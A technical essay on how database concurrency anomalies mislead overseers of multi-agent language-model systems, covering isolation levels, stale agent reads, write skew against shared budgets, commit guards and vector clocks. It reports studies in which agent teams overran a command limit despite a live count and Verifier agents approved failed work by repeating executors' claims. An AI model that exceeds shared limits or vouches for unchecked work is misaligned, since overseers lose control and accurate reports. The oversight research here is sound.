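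Uncommitted values can mislead even if no transaction aborts. Berenson and colleagues give a version of the 40-dollar transfer in which the reader sees *x* after the withdrawal and *y* before the deposit, for a total of 60. An overseer would conclude that 40 dollars had disappeared. The SQL standard's wording could suggest that only reads followed by an abort are a problem, so Berenson and colleagues argue for a broad interpretation that forbids reading any uncommitted value, since this might lead to an anomaly.

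In a non-repeatable read, also called a fuzzy read, a committed value changes between two readings in the same transaction:

r2[x=50] w1[x=10] c1 r2[x=10] c2

Suppose the overseer is a program that reads a balance of 50 dollars in the pot, approves a 30-dollar purchase, and then reads the pot again to fill in the approval record. The second read returns 10 dollars, so the record shows a 30-dollar approval with 10 dollars available. Anyone who later reviews the program's decisions would conclude that it ignored the budget.

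A phantom is a new or changed record that alters the result of a search. Let P be the set of agents that may spend money and *n* a separate count of them:

r2[P] w1[insert agent 5 into P] w1[n=5] c1 r2[n=5] c2

The overseer lists four agents, then reads a count of five because another agent was registered between the two reads. The overseer might suspect that somebody is running an agent outside the register and revoke every permission as a precaution. Locking the four existing entries would not have prevented this, since the fifth didn't exist yet. The database would need a predicate lock, which covers every entry that meets the search condition, including entries not yet created.

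The total of 140 dollars is an example of read skew, in which the reader sees one record as it was before another task's change and a second record as it was after. An overseer who believed that total might approve an order for 120 dollars. Both values were committed and current when the overseer read them, so checking each value's freshness would not reveal the error.

Adya classifies anomalies by the arrows that form the cycle. An arrow runs from one transaction to another if the second overwrote the first's value, read the first's value, or later overwrote a value the first had read. The read-skew cycle contains one arrow of the last kind, from the overseer's reading of *x* to the transfer. Jepsen, a project that tests databases, finds the older definitions less useful for distributed systems because they rely on the order of events, while Adya's rely mostly on dependencies between transactions.

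### What each isolation level excludes

Databases offer several isolation levels, most of them named in the SQL standard, and weaker levels let more work run at once. Under snapshot isolation, which Berenson and colleagues defined, each transaction reads the data as committed at the moment it started, whatever others write later. Readers therefore never wait for writers, as they can under locking. When a transaction tries to commit, the database aborts it if another transaction has committed a change to any record it also changed since it started.

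The following table shows which of the four anomalies each level allows, according to Berenson and colleagues.

| Isolation level | Dirty read | Non-repeatable read | Phantom | Read skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read uncommitted | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Read committed | Excluded | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Repeatable read | Excluded | Excluded | Possible | Excluded |
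| Snapshot isolation | Excluded | Excluded | Sometimes possible | Excluded |
| Serializable | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

Snapshot isolation prevents only some phantoms. A reader who repeats a search always gets the same result, but two tasks can each run a search and then add a record that the other's search missed. The error is then in what the tasks write, as it is in a lost update or in write skew (separate writes that together break a rule).

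Snapshot isolation looks almost ideal for an overseer who only reads, because the records agree with each other. A person who spends three minutes on the accounts sees 50 and 50 throughout, however many transfers agents make. But the last figure is three minutes old when the person reaches it, whereas under read committed it would be fresh, so the snapshot lengthens the read-to-action gap.

Many overseers have weaker isolation than this without choosing it. Fekete, Liarokapis and colleagues note in *Making Snapshot Isolation Serializable* that all major database products came with non-serializable defaults. In June 2017 the default in almost all SQL databases was read committed, which allows three of the four anomalies. Product labels can also mislead, since the "serializable" level in Oracle 12c was really snapshot isolation.

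The total a dashboard shows also depends on how it queries the data. Berenson and colleagues describe an Oracle isolation level that gives each SQL statement its own snapshot. At that level, a dashboard that fetches both pots in one statement would get a coherent total, but one that uses a separate statement for each pot could show 140 dollars. If the second pot is an account with an outside payment service, no database transaction covers both readings, and read skew is possible at any isolation level.

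### Defining isolation by what a reader can observe

An overseer normally sees only the values returned, so cannot draw a precedence graph, which requires the order of everyone's reads and writes. *Transaction Isolation Models* (2025) points out that conditions on reads are central to any formal definition of isolation, because nobody could observe a difference if transactions only wrote. A later paper also titled *Seeing is Believing* (Crooks, Pu and colleagues, 2017) defines isolation entirely by what a database client can observe.

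In this model, the database is a sequence of states that starts in *s*₀, and each transaction moves it to the next state. The state just before a transaction *T* is its parent state. If *T* reads the value *v* from record *k*, the read states of that operation are all states up to the parent in which *k* holds *v*. If *T* wrote the value itself, any state up to the parent counts. A state is complete for *T* if it is a read state of every operation in *T*, so that *T* could have read everything from that one state.

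Each isolation level then becomes a test for each transaction. The database satisfies the level if there is some order in which all the transactions pass.

| Level | Test for each transaction *T* |
|---|---|
| Read uncommitted | None |
| Read committed | Every operation has at least one read state |
| Snapshot isolation | Some state is complete for *T*, and no record that *T* writes changed between that state and the parent |
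| Serializability | The parent state is complete for *T* |
| Strict serializability | The parent state is complete, and *T* follows every transaction that committed before *T* started |

Crooks and colleagues prove that these tests are equivalent to the corresponding definitions based on graphs.

In the example with the 140-dollar total, the transfer moves the database from *s*₀ = (50, 50) to *s*₁ = (10, 90). The overseer reads *x* = 50, whose read state is *s*₀, and *y* = 90, whose read state is *s*₁. This reading passes the test for read committed because each value comes from a real state, but it fails the test for snapshot isolation because no state contains both values.

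An overseer with a log of past states could run this check on a report before acting on it. Crooks and colleagues assume that every value is unique, but a balance of 50 dollars can recur, so the log would have to identify each version of a record. Matching version numbers or timestamps would be safer than matching amounts.

However, the isolation level requires every transaction to pass the test, including those the overseer never sees. An overseer that writes nothing always meets the condition about changed records, so its reading passes the test for snapshot isolation if there is at least one complete state. A reading that passes can still lead the overseer to a false conclusion about the agents.

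### The audit that makes a valid history impossible

*A Read-Only Transaction Anomaly Under Snapshot Isolation* (Fekete, O'Neil and O'Neil, 2004) gives an example in which a read-only transaction causes an anomaly under snapshot isolation, even though the transactions that write would be serializable by themselves. People had widely assumed this was impossible, because a read-only transaction reads a complete snapshot of committed data and changes nothing.

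A customer has a checking account *x* and a savings account *y*, both at 0. Transaction 1 deposits 20 in savings. Transaction 2 withdraws 10 from checking, and charges a penalty of 1 if the withdrawal makes the two accounts' combined balance negative. Transaction 3 is an audit that reads both balances. The history is

r2[x=0] r2[y=0] r1[y=0] w1[y=20] c1 r3[x=0] r3[y=20] c3 w2[x=−11] c2

The withdrawal starts first and reads two empty accounts. The deposit commits while the withdrawal is still running. The audit then starts, reads (0, 20) and finishes. The withdrawal still uses its own snapshot, in which the combined balance is 0, so it deducts 10 plus the penalty. Snapshot isolation lets both the deposit and the withdrawal commit because they wrote to different accounts. The final balances are (−11, 20).

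Three transactions can run one at a time in six orders:

| Order | What the audit reads | Final balances |
|---|---|---|
| Audit, deposit, withdrawal | (0, 0) | (−10, 20) |
| Audit, withdrawal, deposit | (0, 0) | (−11, 20) |
| Deposit, audit, withdrawal | (0, 20) | (−10, 20) |
| Deposit, withdrawal, audit | (−10, 20) | (−10, 20) |
| Withdrawal, audit, deposit | (−11, 0) | (−11, 20) |
| Withdrawal, deposit, audit | (−11, 20) | (−11, 20) |

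The audit can read (0, 20) in only one order, and in that order the customer pays no penalty. In the actual history, the audit reads (0, 20) and the final balances are (−11, 20), a combination that no order allows.

Without the audit there would be no anomaly, because the bank could have processed the withdrawal before the deposit and ended with the same balances. In the precedence graph, one arrow joins the two writers, from the withdrawal to the deposit, because the withdrawal read the savings account before the deposit changed it. The audit completes a cycle by adding an arrow from the deposit, whose result it read, and another to the withdrawal, which later changed the checking balance the audit had read. Two of the three arrows lead from a transaction that read a value to one that later overwrote it. Snapshot isolation excludes cycles with only one such arrow, like the one in read skew,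 but allows this cycle.

Under the method of Crooks and colleagues, if we order the transactions as deposit, audit, withdrawal, the audit reads from its parent state and passes even the test for serializability. The withdrawal fails that test because it read an older state in which savings were 0. If we put the withdrawal before the deposit instead, both writers pass and the audit fails, since no state in that order has a checking balance of 0 and savings of 20. The pair (0, 20) was the committed state of the accounts when the auditor read them, but no serial order could produce both that reading and the later result, and the auditor cannot tell this from its own figures.

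An auditor reading the records the next morning would see 20 dollars in savings, then a 10-dollar withdrawal with an overdraft penalty, and would probably conclude, wrongly, that the withdrawal program had broken its own rule. If that program were an AI agent, its overseer might suspend it for charging an unjustified fee, although it had applied the rule correctly to the data it had read.

In *What Fekete’s Anomaly Can Teach Us About Isolation*, Brooker (2025) recalls finding the example "spooky" at first and asks whether it is just an elaborate form of write skew. In both anomalies, a task writes on the basis of a record that another task is changing. But in write skew, the writers alone produce a result that no serial order allows, so someone who checks the final state against the rules may find it. In Fekete’s anomaly, the final state is valid, and only the person who read the state partway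 through has a false account of what happened.

A similar case could arise whenever agents work in batches. *PG Manual*, a mailing-list thread, discusses a warning in the PostgreSQL database manual that a reader may see a batch marked as complete but miss one of its records. Suppose agent 1 sees that batch 7 is open and starts to prepare an entry for it. Agent 2 then closes the batch, and the overseer sees that it is closed, adds up the entries and signs off on the total. Agent 1 then commits its entry to batch 7, which snapshot isolation permits because the two agents wrote to different records. The signed total is now wrong, even though closing the batch was supposed to make it final.

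It is hard to say how often this happens. Fekete, Liarokapis and colleagues report that TPC-C, a standard benchmark that imitates a wholesaler's order system, runs under snapshot isolation without serialization anomalies. Designers of an agent team can't assume the same, because this kind of analysis requires knowing in advance what each program reads and writes, and agents choose their steps as they go.

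*Serializable Isolation for Snapshot Databases* (Cahill, Röhm and Fekete, 2008) describes a change to the database that detects dangerous patterns during operation and aborts one of the transactions involved. The audit must run under this scheme too, because the database has to track what the auditor reads. Alternatively, the auditor can take the snapshot when no writing task is unfinished. Every later task then starts from the state the auditor saw, so the audit cannot complete a cycle. Such moments are common when tasks last milliseconds, but a busy agent team may go hours without one.

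### Khan's five anomalies for language-model agents

Khan applies this approach to language-model agents and catalogues five anomalies. Khan formalises four of them in a model with a single shared store. The fifth, split view, needs replicas, so Khan treats it separately.

| Anomaly | What happens | Closest classical relative |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | Another agent changes a value while the first is generating text from it | Non-repeatable read, in the broad sense |
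| Phantom tool | An agent plans to use a tool, and someone removes it before the call | Phantom, applied to the list of tools |
| Causal cascade | An agent's result survives although the system has cancelled work it relied on | Dirty read, and the chain of aborts that should follow it |
| Tool-effect reordering | An agent's actions take effect in a different order from the one it intended | Non-atomic commit |
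| Split view | Two agents read different values of one record from different replicas | Disagreement between replicas |

Stale generation occurs when one agent reads a record at time *r*, another writes a different value to it at time *w*, and the first agent commits its own work at time *t*, with *r* < *w* < *t*. This is closer to the broad form of the non-repeatable read than to write skew, to which Khan loosely compares it. Berenson and colleagues write that broad form as r1[x]…w2[x]…c1, and like stale generation, it requires no second read.

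Khan's definition of stale generation, like the broad definitions, includes harmless cases. Khan's example of an agent that booked a flight for a trip's old date meets the definition, but the history may be serializable, since the same wrong booking would result if the agent had finished just before the user changed the date. It becomes an isolation anomaly if the date change included a check for existing bookings that found none. The booking would then have to come before the change, because it used the old date, and after it, because the check didn't find it. An overseer who sees a stale-generation warning therefore knows that a value changed during the work, but not whether careful sequential work would have avoided the outcome.

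Khan's rates of 1, 35 and 100 percent come from three workloads, each run 100 times with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The lowest and highest rates were built into the design of their workloads. In the 1 percent workload, a planner and an executor worked strictly in sequence. In the 100 percent workload, an editor and a reviewer both had to read a document before either wrote to it. Only the 35 percent rate was open to chance, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 26 to 44, and it comes from one ticket-handling design with a reporter, a triager and an engineer.

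Khan also tried six scenarios modelled on published examples for agent developers. Stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 sessions of the one scenario in which agents shared a workspace they could all edit, and in none of the 500 sessions of the other five. Khan found no cases in 600 recorded runs from existing agent systems, but few of those runs contained shared state that one agent read before another changed it. The 600 runs were the 48 percent of the collection that Khan's software could parse.

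Khan examined two agent frameworks for this purpose, LangGraph and Letta. Both reload their shared state each time the model generates text, which closes most of the gap. This seems to conflict with the *S-Bus* finding that most of the state behind a step came from earlier in the conversation. The likely explanation is that a framework can refresh only the state it manages, so a file or web page that an agent opened ten steps ago stays in the context as it was when the agent opened it.

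Khan's test of whether stale readings change decisions is more useful for oversight. Khan replayed cases from the ticket and document workloads with the up-to-date value in place of the old one. The editor, whose text didn't depend on the reading, never changed its decision in 100 cases. The engineer changed its decision in 18 of 33 cases, and the reviewer in all 43. In each of those 43 cases, the reviewer had read the record before anyone had written to it, so it had assessed a document that wasn't there yet. A language model judged most of the comparisons, but a human coder agreed with it on 59 of 60 sampled comparisons. The reviewer's job is close to an overseer's, and an agent that only judges what it has read has no other basis for its output when the reading is stale.

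On the same workloads, Khan tested a runtime based on snapshot isolation that also checked, whenever an agent wrote something, whether the data it had read was still current. Stale generation in the ticket workload fell from 33 percent in an unguarded comparison run to 3 percent. In the three sessions where it still occurred, the triager read the first version of a ticket, wrote nothing to the shared state, and passed the work on, so the runtime had no write to check. An overseer who approves an action by sending a message would bypass the check in the same way, so the approval should be a write that the database can validate.

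### A transcript in the wrong order

Tool-effect reordering can mislead even an overseer who has the complete transcript. Khan found it in LangGraph's standard component for executing tool calls. When a model requests several calls in one turn, the component starts them all at once, and each takes effect when it finishes. The component then lists the results in the order the model requested the calls.

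Khan gave three models a task with five steps that depend on each other, from creating a database to sending live traffic to it. GPT-4o mini requested several calls in one turn in all 30 runs, and the calls took effect in the wrong order in 22 of them. Llama 3.2 requested several calls in one turn in 3 of 30 runs, and the calls took effect in the wrong order in 2 of those. Claude Haiku 4.5 always made one call at a time and avoided the problem. In some runs, the live traffic went to a database that didn't exist yet.

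In all 33 turns with several calls, the transcript showed the intended order, even though the effects had happened in a different order in 24 of them. An overseer looking for the cause of a failure would see the correct steps in the correct order, and might blame the database. Khan simulated the tools and their delays, so we can't use the 24 cases to estimate how often real tools would finish out of order. But it is clear from the controls that differences in delay caused the reordering. The order of the effects matched the tools' delays exactly, and when all tools took equally long, the order was right every time. Running the calls one after another also gave the right order in all 33 turns.

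### Whether agents fall outside the classical theory

Khan calls the work a "port" of classical concurrency theory and doesn't claim a new theory. But Khan argues that three features of agents fall outside the classical theory's assumptions: text generation has no time limit, the list of available tools can change, and actions in the outside world are irreversible.

Slow generation worsens the drawbacks of the known remedies, but it does not make the anomalies new. A history records the order of steps and not their duration, so the definitions apply equally to a transaction that takes a millisecond and one that takes an hour. Berenson and colleagues already considered long transactions, expecting snapshot isolation to abort many of those that compete with short ones and noting that locks would make the short ones wait.

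A better reason to doubt that isolation theory fits agents is that their work rarely has the boundaries of a transaction. Each tool call usually runs as a separate transaction. Even if the database makes every call serializable, an agent can still act on something it read 15 steps earlier, because the database has no record that the two calls belong together. To apply the theory, a developer has to decide where an agent's task begins and ends, and which items in its context count as reads.

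Changing tool lists fit the old theory of isolation fairly well. Berenson and colleagues define a data item broadly enough to include a whole table or a message in a queue, so a list of tools can count as one too. If the system stores the list in the database and treats each plan as a read of it, removing a tool is an ordinary conflicting write. Khan is right that current systems seldom do this, but that is a flaw in how they are built.

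Irreversible actions are the most serious of the three. The classical theory assumes that an abort restores the earlier values, but an abort cannot recall an email or a payment. Ordinary databases have this problem too, for example when a cash machine pays out notes, and the usual solution is to delay the outside action until the transaction has committed. Agents often can't wait that long, because they need the result of one outside action to choose the next. For example, an agent may have to book a flight before it knows which hotel nights to reserve. If the transaction then aborts, the database removes the booking from the shared record, and an overseer who reads that record at the serializable level will find no flight, even though the booking with the airline still exists.

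## Shared rules that break although every agent's step passes

A joint rule is a condition on the whole shared state that an overseer can't confirm from any single agent's record. The team's 100-dollar limit is a joint rule because it applies to the sum of everyone's purchases. An overseer who checks each agent separately can pass every step even though the team has exceeded the limit. Two isolation anomalies, lost update and write skew, cause this. Both leave an error in the shared state itself, so the error remains when all replicas agree.

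### Two purchases of 30 dollars

Just after an exchange, both replicas of the ledger again show 60 dollars spent. Agent 1 reads replica A, sees 40 dollars left and buys a software licence for 30. A few seconds later, agent 3 reads replica B, which still shows 40 dollars left, and buys a desk for 30. The team has now spent 120 dollars.

What the ledger shows after the next exchange depends on how it stores the spending. Suppose it holds a single total, *x*, and settles conflicts by keeping the latest write. In the notation for histories, with each agent's number on its steps:

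r1[x=60] r3[x=60] w1[x=90] c1 w3[x=90] c3

Both replicas settle on 90. This is a lost update, in which two tasks read the same value, each calculates a new value from it, and the later write replaces the earlier one. If the agents had taken turns, the second would have read 90 and found only 10 dollars left. Instead, the ledger shows 10 dollars left when the team is already 20 dollars over its limit. The two database migrations numbered 267 in Meiklejohn's example were also a lost update.

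Now suppose the ledger keeps two subtotals, *a* for purchases entered at replica A and *b* for those entered at replica B, with the rule *a* + *b* ≤ 100:

r1[a=35] r1[b=25] r3[a=35] r3[b=25] w1[a=65] c1 w3[b=55] c3

No write replaces another, and the ledger correctly shows 65 + 55 = 120. This is write skew, in which two tasks read overlapping data and write to different items. Each write satisfies the rule given the data its task read, but together the writes break it.

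An overseer who reviews the agents one by one will miss both errors. Agent 1's transcript shows a total of 60, a purchase of 30 and a new total of 90, which is within the limit. Agent 3's transcript shows the same, and every figure in it is what the ledger returned. With write skew, the overseer may later notice the total of 120 but can't find a purchase that broke the limit, while with a lost update even the total looks fine. To find either error, someone has to compare the two transcripts and notice that both agents started from the same 60.

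A central database would not prevent this, because both agents could read 60 from it before either wrote. Snapshot isolation would stop the lost update, in which both agents changed the same record, but not the write skew.

The possible overshoot grows with the number of agents. If *n* agents all read the same running total *s* and each keeps its own spending within what remains of the limit *L*, the actual total can reach *s* + *n*(*L* − *s*). For example, if four agents each see that 60 dollars of a 100-dollar limit have been spent, the total can reach 220 dollars. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves that two or more agents that check only their own spending cannot protect a shared budget.

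### A repair and a copy on one Kubernetes cluster

Lyu and colleagues recorded an anomaly of this kind on a live Kubernetes cluster. A deployment is a service that Kubernetes keeps running, and its image is the packaged program it runs. A faulty rollout had left three deployments (geo, profile and reservation) on a wrong image. Agent A had to find and repair all the affected deployments. Agent B had to prepare a canary for geo, a trial copy that would receive a small share of live traffic at the next release. It was told to read geo's current image and create, but not start, a deployment called geo-canary with the same image.

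| Seconds | Step | The agent's view afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The faulty rollout has put the bad image on geo, profile and reservation | – |
| Before 4.5 | A lists the deployments | Three deployments need repair |
| 4.5 | B reads geo's image | The bad image is geo's current one |
| 6.1 | B creates geo-canary with that image | The canary matches geo |
| 8.2 | A puts the right image on its three deployments | Every deployment on A's list is repaired |

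Both agents reported success, but the canary kept the bad image. This could not have happened if the agents had run one after the other, in either order. If A had run first, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had run first, A would have found the canary as a fourth faulty deployment. The precedence graph has a cycle, with an arrow from A to B because A listed the deployments before B added one, and an arrow from B to A because B read geo's image before A changed it. This is a form of write skew in which one of the reads was a search, and the canary was a phantom for A.

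The error is also silent. The canary isn't running, so it raises no alarm until the release sends live traffic to it.

Lyu and colleagues write that no stronger model would have acted differently, since every step was correct when the agent took it. This is convincing for the steps in the table, but less so for what A did next. A's closing check listed the new canary, and A decided that it was outside the incident. A more careful agent might have asked why a new deployment used the image A had just removed from three others. But A couldn't tell from the listing whether another agent had chosen that image on purpose, so reporting the canary would have been safer than changing it.

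An overseer could have caught the error after both agents had finished by checking the cluster-wide rule that no deployment may carry the bad image. That would have been soon enough because the canary does nothing until the release. If the agents had been making purchases, a check at that point would have come after the money had been spent.

A final check also depends on who makes it. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of three agents with separate permissions. A Planner reads the full requirements, an Executor edits files and runs commands, and a Verifier gives the verdict after reading the requirements and the evidence. When Verifiers gave a verdict on work that failed an automatic grader, they approved it 49 percent of the time. Some approved without checking the evidence, and others repeated the Executor's claim that the work was complete. Verifiers like these could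 easily have accepted the two reports of success from the cluster.

### Why separate write areas do not help

A common precaution is to give each agent its own files. According to Lyu and colleagues, Claude Code's agent teams receive instructions to work on separate sets of files. This prevents lost updates, because no two agents write to the same item. It does not prevent write skew, because in write skew the agents already write to different items. The agents on the cluster already kept their writes separate, since A changed only existing deployments and B only created a new one.

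*Position*, a set of slides from the 2026 ICML conference that argues for concurrency control in agent systems, gives an example from programming. One agent reads utils.py and then writes main.py, which calls a function from it. While the first agent is writing, another agent renames that function in utils.py. Each agent has written only to its own file, but the program fails because main.py imports a name that no longer exists.

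The general condition, which Heng takes from a 1966 paper by Bernstein, explains what the precaution leaves out. Let *R₁* and *R₂* be everything that two tasks read, and *W₁* and *W₂* everything they write. Neither task can disturb the other if

*W₁* ∩ *W₂* = ∅, *W₁* ∩ *R₂* = ∅ and *W₂* ∩ *R₁* = ∅.

Separate write areas guarantee only that *W₁* and *W₂* don't overlap. The other two conditions are hard to meet with language-model agents, which often search whole repositories or list whole clusters before they begin. Under a joint rule, those conditions can't be met, because each agent must take account of everything the rule covers. Agent 3 must count agent 1's purchases to stay within the limit, even if it never writes to agent 1's entries.

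### A live count that did not stop the overspending

If the problem comes from what agents read, showing them the current total is a natural remedy. Heng tested this on a TeamBench task that limits the whole team to 20 command runs. Heng tried each arrangement five times, with the same model, gpt-6-sol, and the same instructions.

| Arrangement | Runs over the limit | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
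| Team shown the live count | 4 of 5 | Median 29 |
| Limit enforced at commit | 0 of 5 | Exactly 20 in every run |

In the enforced arrangement, the software around the agents kept the count and refused every call after the twentieth, blocking between 1 and 32 calls per run. The team's average score was 0.874, against 0.860 for the ordinary team, so there is no sign that the refusals made the work worse. Five runs are few, but the difference between four violations and none is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.024).

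Heng concludes that showing the live count to every agent did not protect the limit because no agent was responsible for it. Write skew probably accounts for little of the excess. If three agents each checked a current count before every call and started a call only if the count was below 20, then in the worst case all three would see 19 and start at once, making 22 calls. The median with the live count was 29, so unless the agents sent many calls at once, most of the excess must have come from agents that didn't look at the count, or looked and carried on. A single agent working alone stayed within the limit in all five of its runs, though Heng treats this only as a reference point and not as a controlled comparison.

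The live count therefore left two problems unsolved. Agents can still collide between reading the count and acting, and they can ignore what they read. A commit guard, which checks an action at the moment it takes effect, deals with both because it doesn't depend on what the agent sees or whether it is willing to stop. The live count still helped, cutting the median from 70 calls to 29. Similarly, an overseer can use an accurate dashboard to see when a limit is at risk, but the limit holds only if something can refuse the next call.

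A guard must also count what the rule limits. In an earlier series of 27 runs, Heng's guard did not change how many runs passed. It checked an internal ledger, while the task and the grader each used a different measure, and teams issued 22 to 67 commands when the limit was 20. An overseer who saw only that guard's record would have had no reason to intervene.

### Replicas that agree on a wrong state

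Some systems avoid conflicts by merging changes automatically. A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) is a data structure whose replicas accept changes independently and merge them by a fixed rule, so the order in which the changes arrive doesn't matter. It provides strong eventual consistency, which means that any two replicas that have received the same changes are in the same state.

A set of purchases to which agents can only add is a simple CRDT. To merge two replicas, the system keeps every purchase that appears in either. After the merge, both replicas in our example hold the licence and the desk, and both show 120 dollars. No update is lost, but the total still exceeds the limit, and the system can't refuse a purchase during a merge once a shop has accepted it. In Heng's extreme case, two replicas each spend the whole budget *B*, so the merged total is 2*B*.

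A CRDT can still lose updates. A single value that keeps only the latest write is also a CRDT, and it would make both replicas settle on 90. Convergence guarantees that everyone will see the same ledger, but that ledger can still omit a purchase or break the limit.

*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) tested the approach on parallel programming, with up to five agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and writing code in one shared document. Pugachev ran each of six small web-interface tasks 50 times in sequence and 50 times in parallel. In all 600 runs the replicas converged and no merge needed manual repair, but the merged programs sometimes contained duplicate declarations or mismatched types. If two agents each declare the same variable, every replica will hold the same faulty program.

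The experiment is good evidence that convergence and faulty code can occur together, but poor evidence of how often they do. Pugachev inspected 60 of the runs by hand and gives an overall rate of 5 to 10 percent, but also rates of 20 percent for simple tasks and 80 percent for complex ones. These can't all be rates of the same thing, because no mixture of 20 and 80 averages less than 20. An automatic count, however, found fewer compiler errors per thousand characters in the parallel runs than in the sequential ones for five of the six tasks.

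The way the agents divided the work could also lead two of them to do the same item. To claim an item, an agent writes its name next to it, waits 50 milliseconds, and reads the entry again. If its name is still there, it starts. Pugachev offers a proof that at most one agent can succeed, but the proof assumes that the replicas agree by the second reading. The reported delay for updates was 50 milliseconds at the median and 200 at the 95th percentile, so about half the updates would arrive too late for the check. Two agents that claim an item at nearly the same moment could both see their own name and both begin. The replicas would later agree on one owner, and an overseer could not tell from the final record why the work had been done twice.

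### What is known of natural rates

Researchers built most of these cases to fail, as Lyu and colleagues acknowledge. They took five tasks from each of two benchmarks whose tasks never compete for the same object, and wrote a second task to conflict with each one. Agents without any coordination passed 13 percent of the trials on these ten pairs. The original tasks would not have conflicted, so this figure can't serve as an estimate for ordinary work. The TeamBench budget study covers only one task and one model, and Heng calls natural rates "the next question".

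One constructed example is enough to prove that individually correct steps can together break a shared rule. Such examples also show which precautions fail, but not how much effort an overseer should put into the problem.

At least one case comes from released software. Khan reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance, starting from an open issue in the project and using the project's own regression test. This shows that such errors get into real products, but not how often users run into them. Khan leaves finding traces of such failures in production systems to future work.

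Benchmarks of joint programming give indirect evidence. *CooperBench* assigns two agents separate features of the same software that may conflict, and reports an average drop of 30 percent in success compared with one agent working alone. Results from May 2026 show a much smaller gap, with 51 percent of pairs passing when agents shared a code repository, against 56 percent for a single agent (CooperBench, 2026). Teams with a lead agent, a common task list and a shared scratchpad reached 61 percent. How well agents work together thus depends heavily on the software around them. Neither set of results separates conflicts over shared state from other failures, such as vague messages or broken commitments.

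A rough calculation shows what the natural rate depends on. Suppose agents 1 and 3 use one central ledger, each buys something for 30 dollars every ten minutes on average, and each relies on a total it read 81 seconds earlier, the upper estimate from *S-Bus*. Neither will know of the other's purchase if the two purchases fall within 81 seconds of each other. For any purchase by agent 1, the chance that agent 3 makes one in that period, 81 seconds before or after, is

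1 − exp(−162/600) ≈ 24 percent.

Most such collisions do no harm. If the total is 40 dollars or less, the budget has room for both purchases, and if it is above 70, each agent would refuse on its own. The limit breaks only when the total is above 40 but no more than 70. A team might therefore go weeks without a violation if its budgets are generous, but have violations regularly if it tends to spend close to the limit.

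### Whether failure taxonomies would have recorded such errors

If these errors were common, we might expect to find them in studies of why agent teams fail. The best-known classification is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks into 14 types of failure, using labels assigned by a language model. The types fall into three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification.

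Researchers disagree about what MAST implies for shared state. *Position* argues that many failures recorded as poor coordination are concurrency problems. Lyu and colleagues also cite MAST as evidence that such failures are widespread. Khan, however, argues that concurrency failures are largely missing from taxonomies like MAST because current benchmarks rarely make agents compete for the same state.

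The names of the types favour Khan's view. *LumiMAS* (2025) and *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) list six types of misalignment between agents: restarting a conversation, failing to ask for clarification, drifting from the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and acting against one's own reasoning. All six describe how an agent talks or reasons, not a conflict over data. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied MAST to its own agents' runs and put misalignment at 32.3 percent. The two types closest to a lost update, withheld information and ignored input, came to 0.8 and 1.9 percent.

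Conflicts could have occurred in the systems behind MAST, because they shared an orchestrator and a workspace (*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, 2026). But someone labelling the runs would probably have labelled a conflict as something else. An overspent budget looks like a disobeyed instruction. The faulty canary looks like incorrect verification by agent A, and if nobody had tested the canary, the run would have counted as a success. A low count of conflicts in MAST is therefore weak evidence that they are rare, and the large share of misalignment is weak evidence that they are common.

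To count these violations properly, researchers would have to record which version of each item an agent read and which version its write replaced. The transcripts they label in such studies seldom include this information, and Mraz and colleagues found that most current orchestrators do not track it.

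## What partial views allow an overseer to know about the whole system

Someone found the overspent budget and the faulty canary only by comparing the records of several agents. An overseer who tries this while the agents are working won't have the reports still in transit, and may not be able to tell which of two reported events happened first. Researchers in distributed systems have worked out what such an observer can still infer, and some of the limits apply to any observer, however capable.

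### Happened-before and vector clocks

Clocks on different machines never agree exactly, so Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order of events that does not need them. An event *a* happened before an event *b* if one of these conditions holds:

- The same process performed *a* and later *b*.
- *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt.
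- A chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*.

Event *a* happened before event *b* if *a* could have influenced *b*. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other, even if they occurred an hour apart. The causal past of *b* is everything that happened before it, and an agent or overseer at *b* cannot have learned of anything else in the system.

Suppose three agents divide the 100-dollar limit, so that agent 1 may spend 40 dollars and agents 2 and 3 may spend 30 each. They can pass unused allowance to one another by message.

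| Event | What happens | Allowance afterwards | Vector clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | Agent 1 sends 20 dollars to agent 2 | Agent 1 has 20 | (1, 0, 0) |
| b₁ | Agent 2 receives the 20 dollars | Agent 2 has 50 | (1, 1, 0) |
| b₂ | Agent 2 sends 10 dollars to agent 3 | Agent 2 has 40 | (1, 2, 0) |
| c₁ | Agent 3 reads a price list | Agent 3 has 30 | (0, 0, 1) |
| c₂ | Agent 3 receives the 10 dollars | Agent 3 has 40 | (1, 2, 2) |

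A vector clock is a list of counters, one for each agent. An agent adds one to its own counter at every event and attaches the whole list to every message it sends. For each counter, the receiver keeps the larger of its current value and the value in the message, then adds one to its own counter. The clock of c₂ therefore shows that one event of agent 1 could have influenced agent 3, although these two agents never exchanged a message.

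One event happened before another exactly when none of its counters is larger than the other's and the two clocks differ. By this test, a₁ happened before c₂, while a₁ and c₁ are concurrent. A single counter per event would not be enough to determine this order. Rutgers University's *Logical clocks* explains that an event with a lower number need not have happened before one with a higher number. With single counters, c₁ would get the number 1 and b₁ the number 2, and an overseer might wrongly infer that the price list influenced agent 2's larger allowance.

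Such records cover only the channels the system's designers know about. If agents also communicate through another channel, two events can look concurrent even though one influenced the other.

### A valid and an invalid snapshot

An overseer who asks each agent for its allowance gets answers from slightly different moments. Whether the answers are consistent with each other depends on which events each one reflects.

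Suppose agent 1 answers after a₁, agent 2 after b₁ and agent 3 after c₁. The allowances in this valid snapshot are 20, 50 and 30 dollars, which add up to 100.

Now suppose agent 1 answers just before a₁, while the other two answer as before. The allowances are 40, 50 and 30 dollars, or 120 in total. The snapshot is invalid because it includes the receipt of 20 dollars but not the sending. An overseer might conclude that agent 2 had raised its own allowance.

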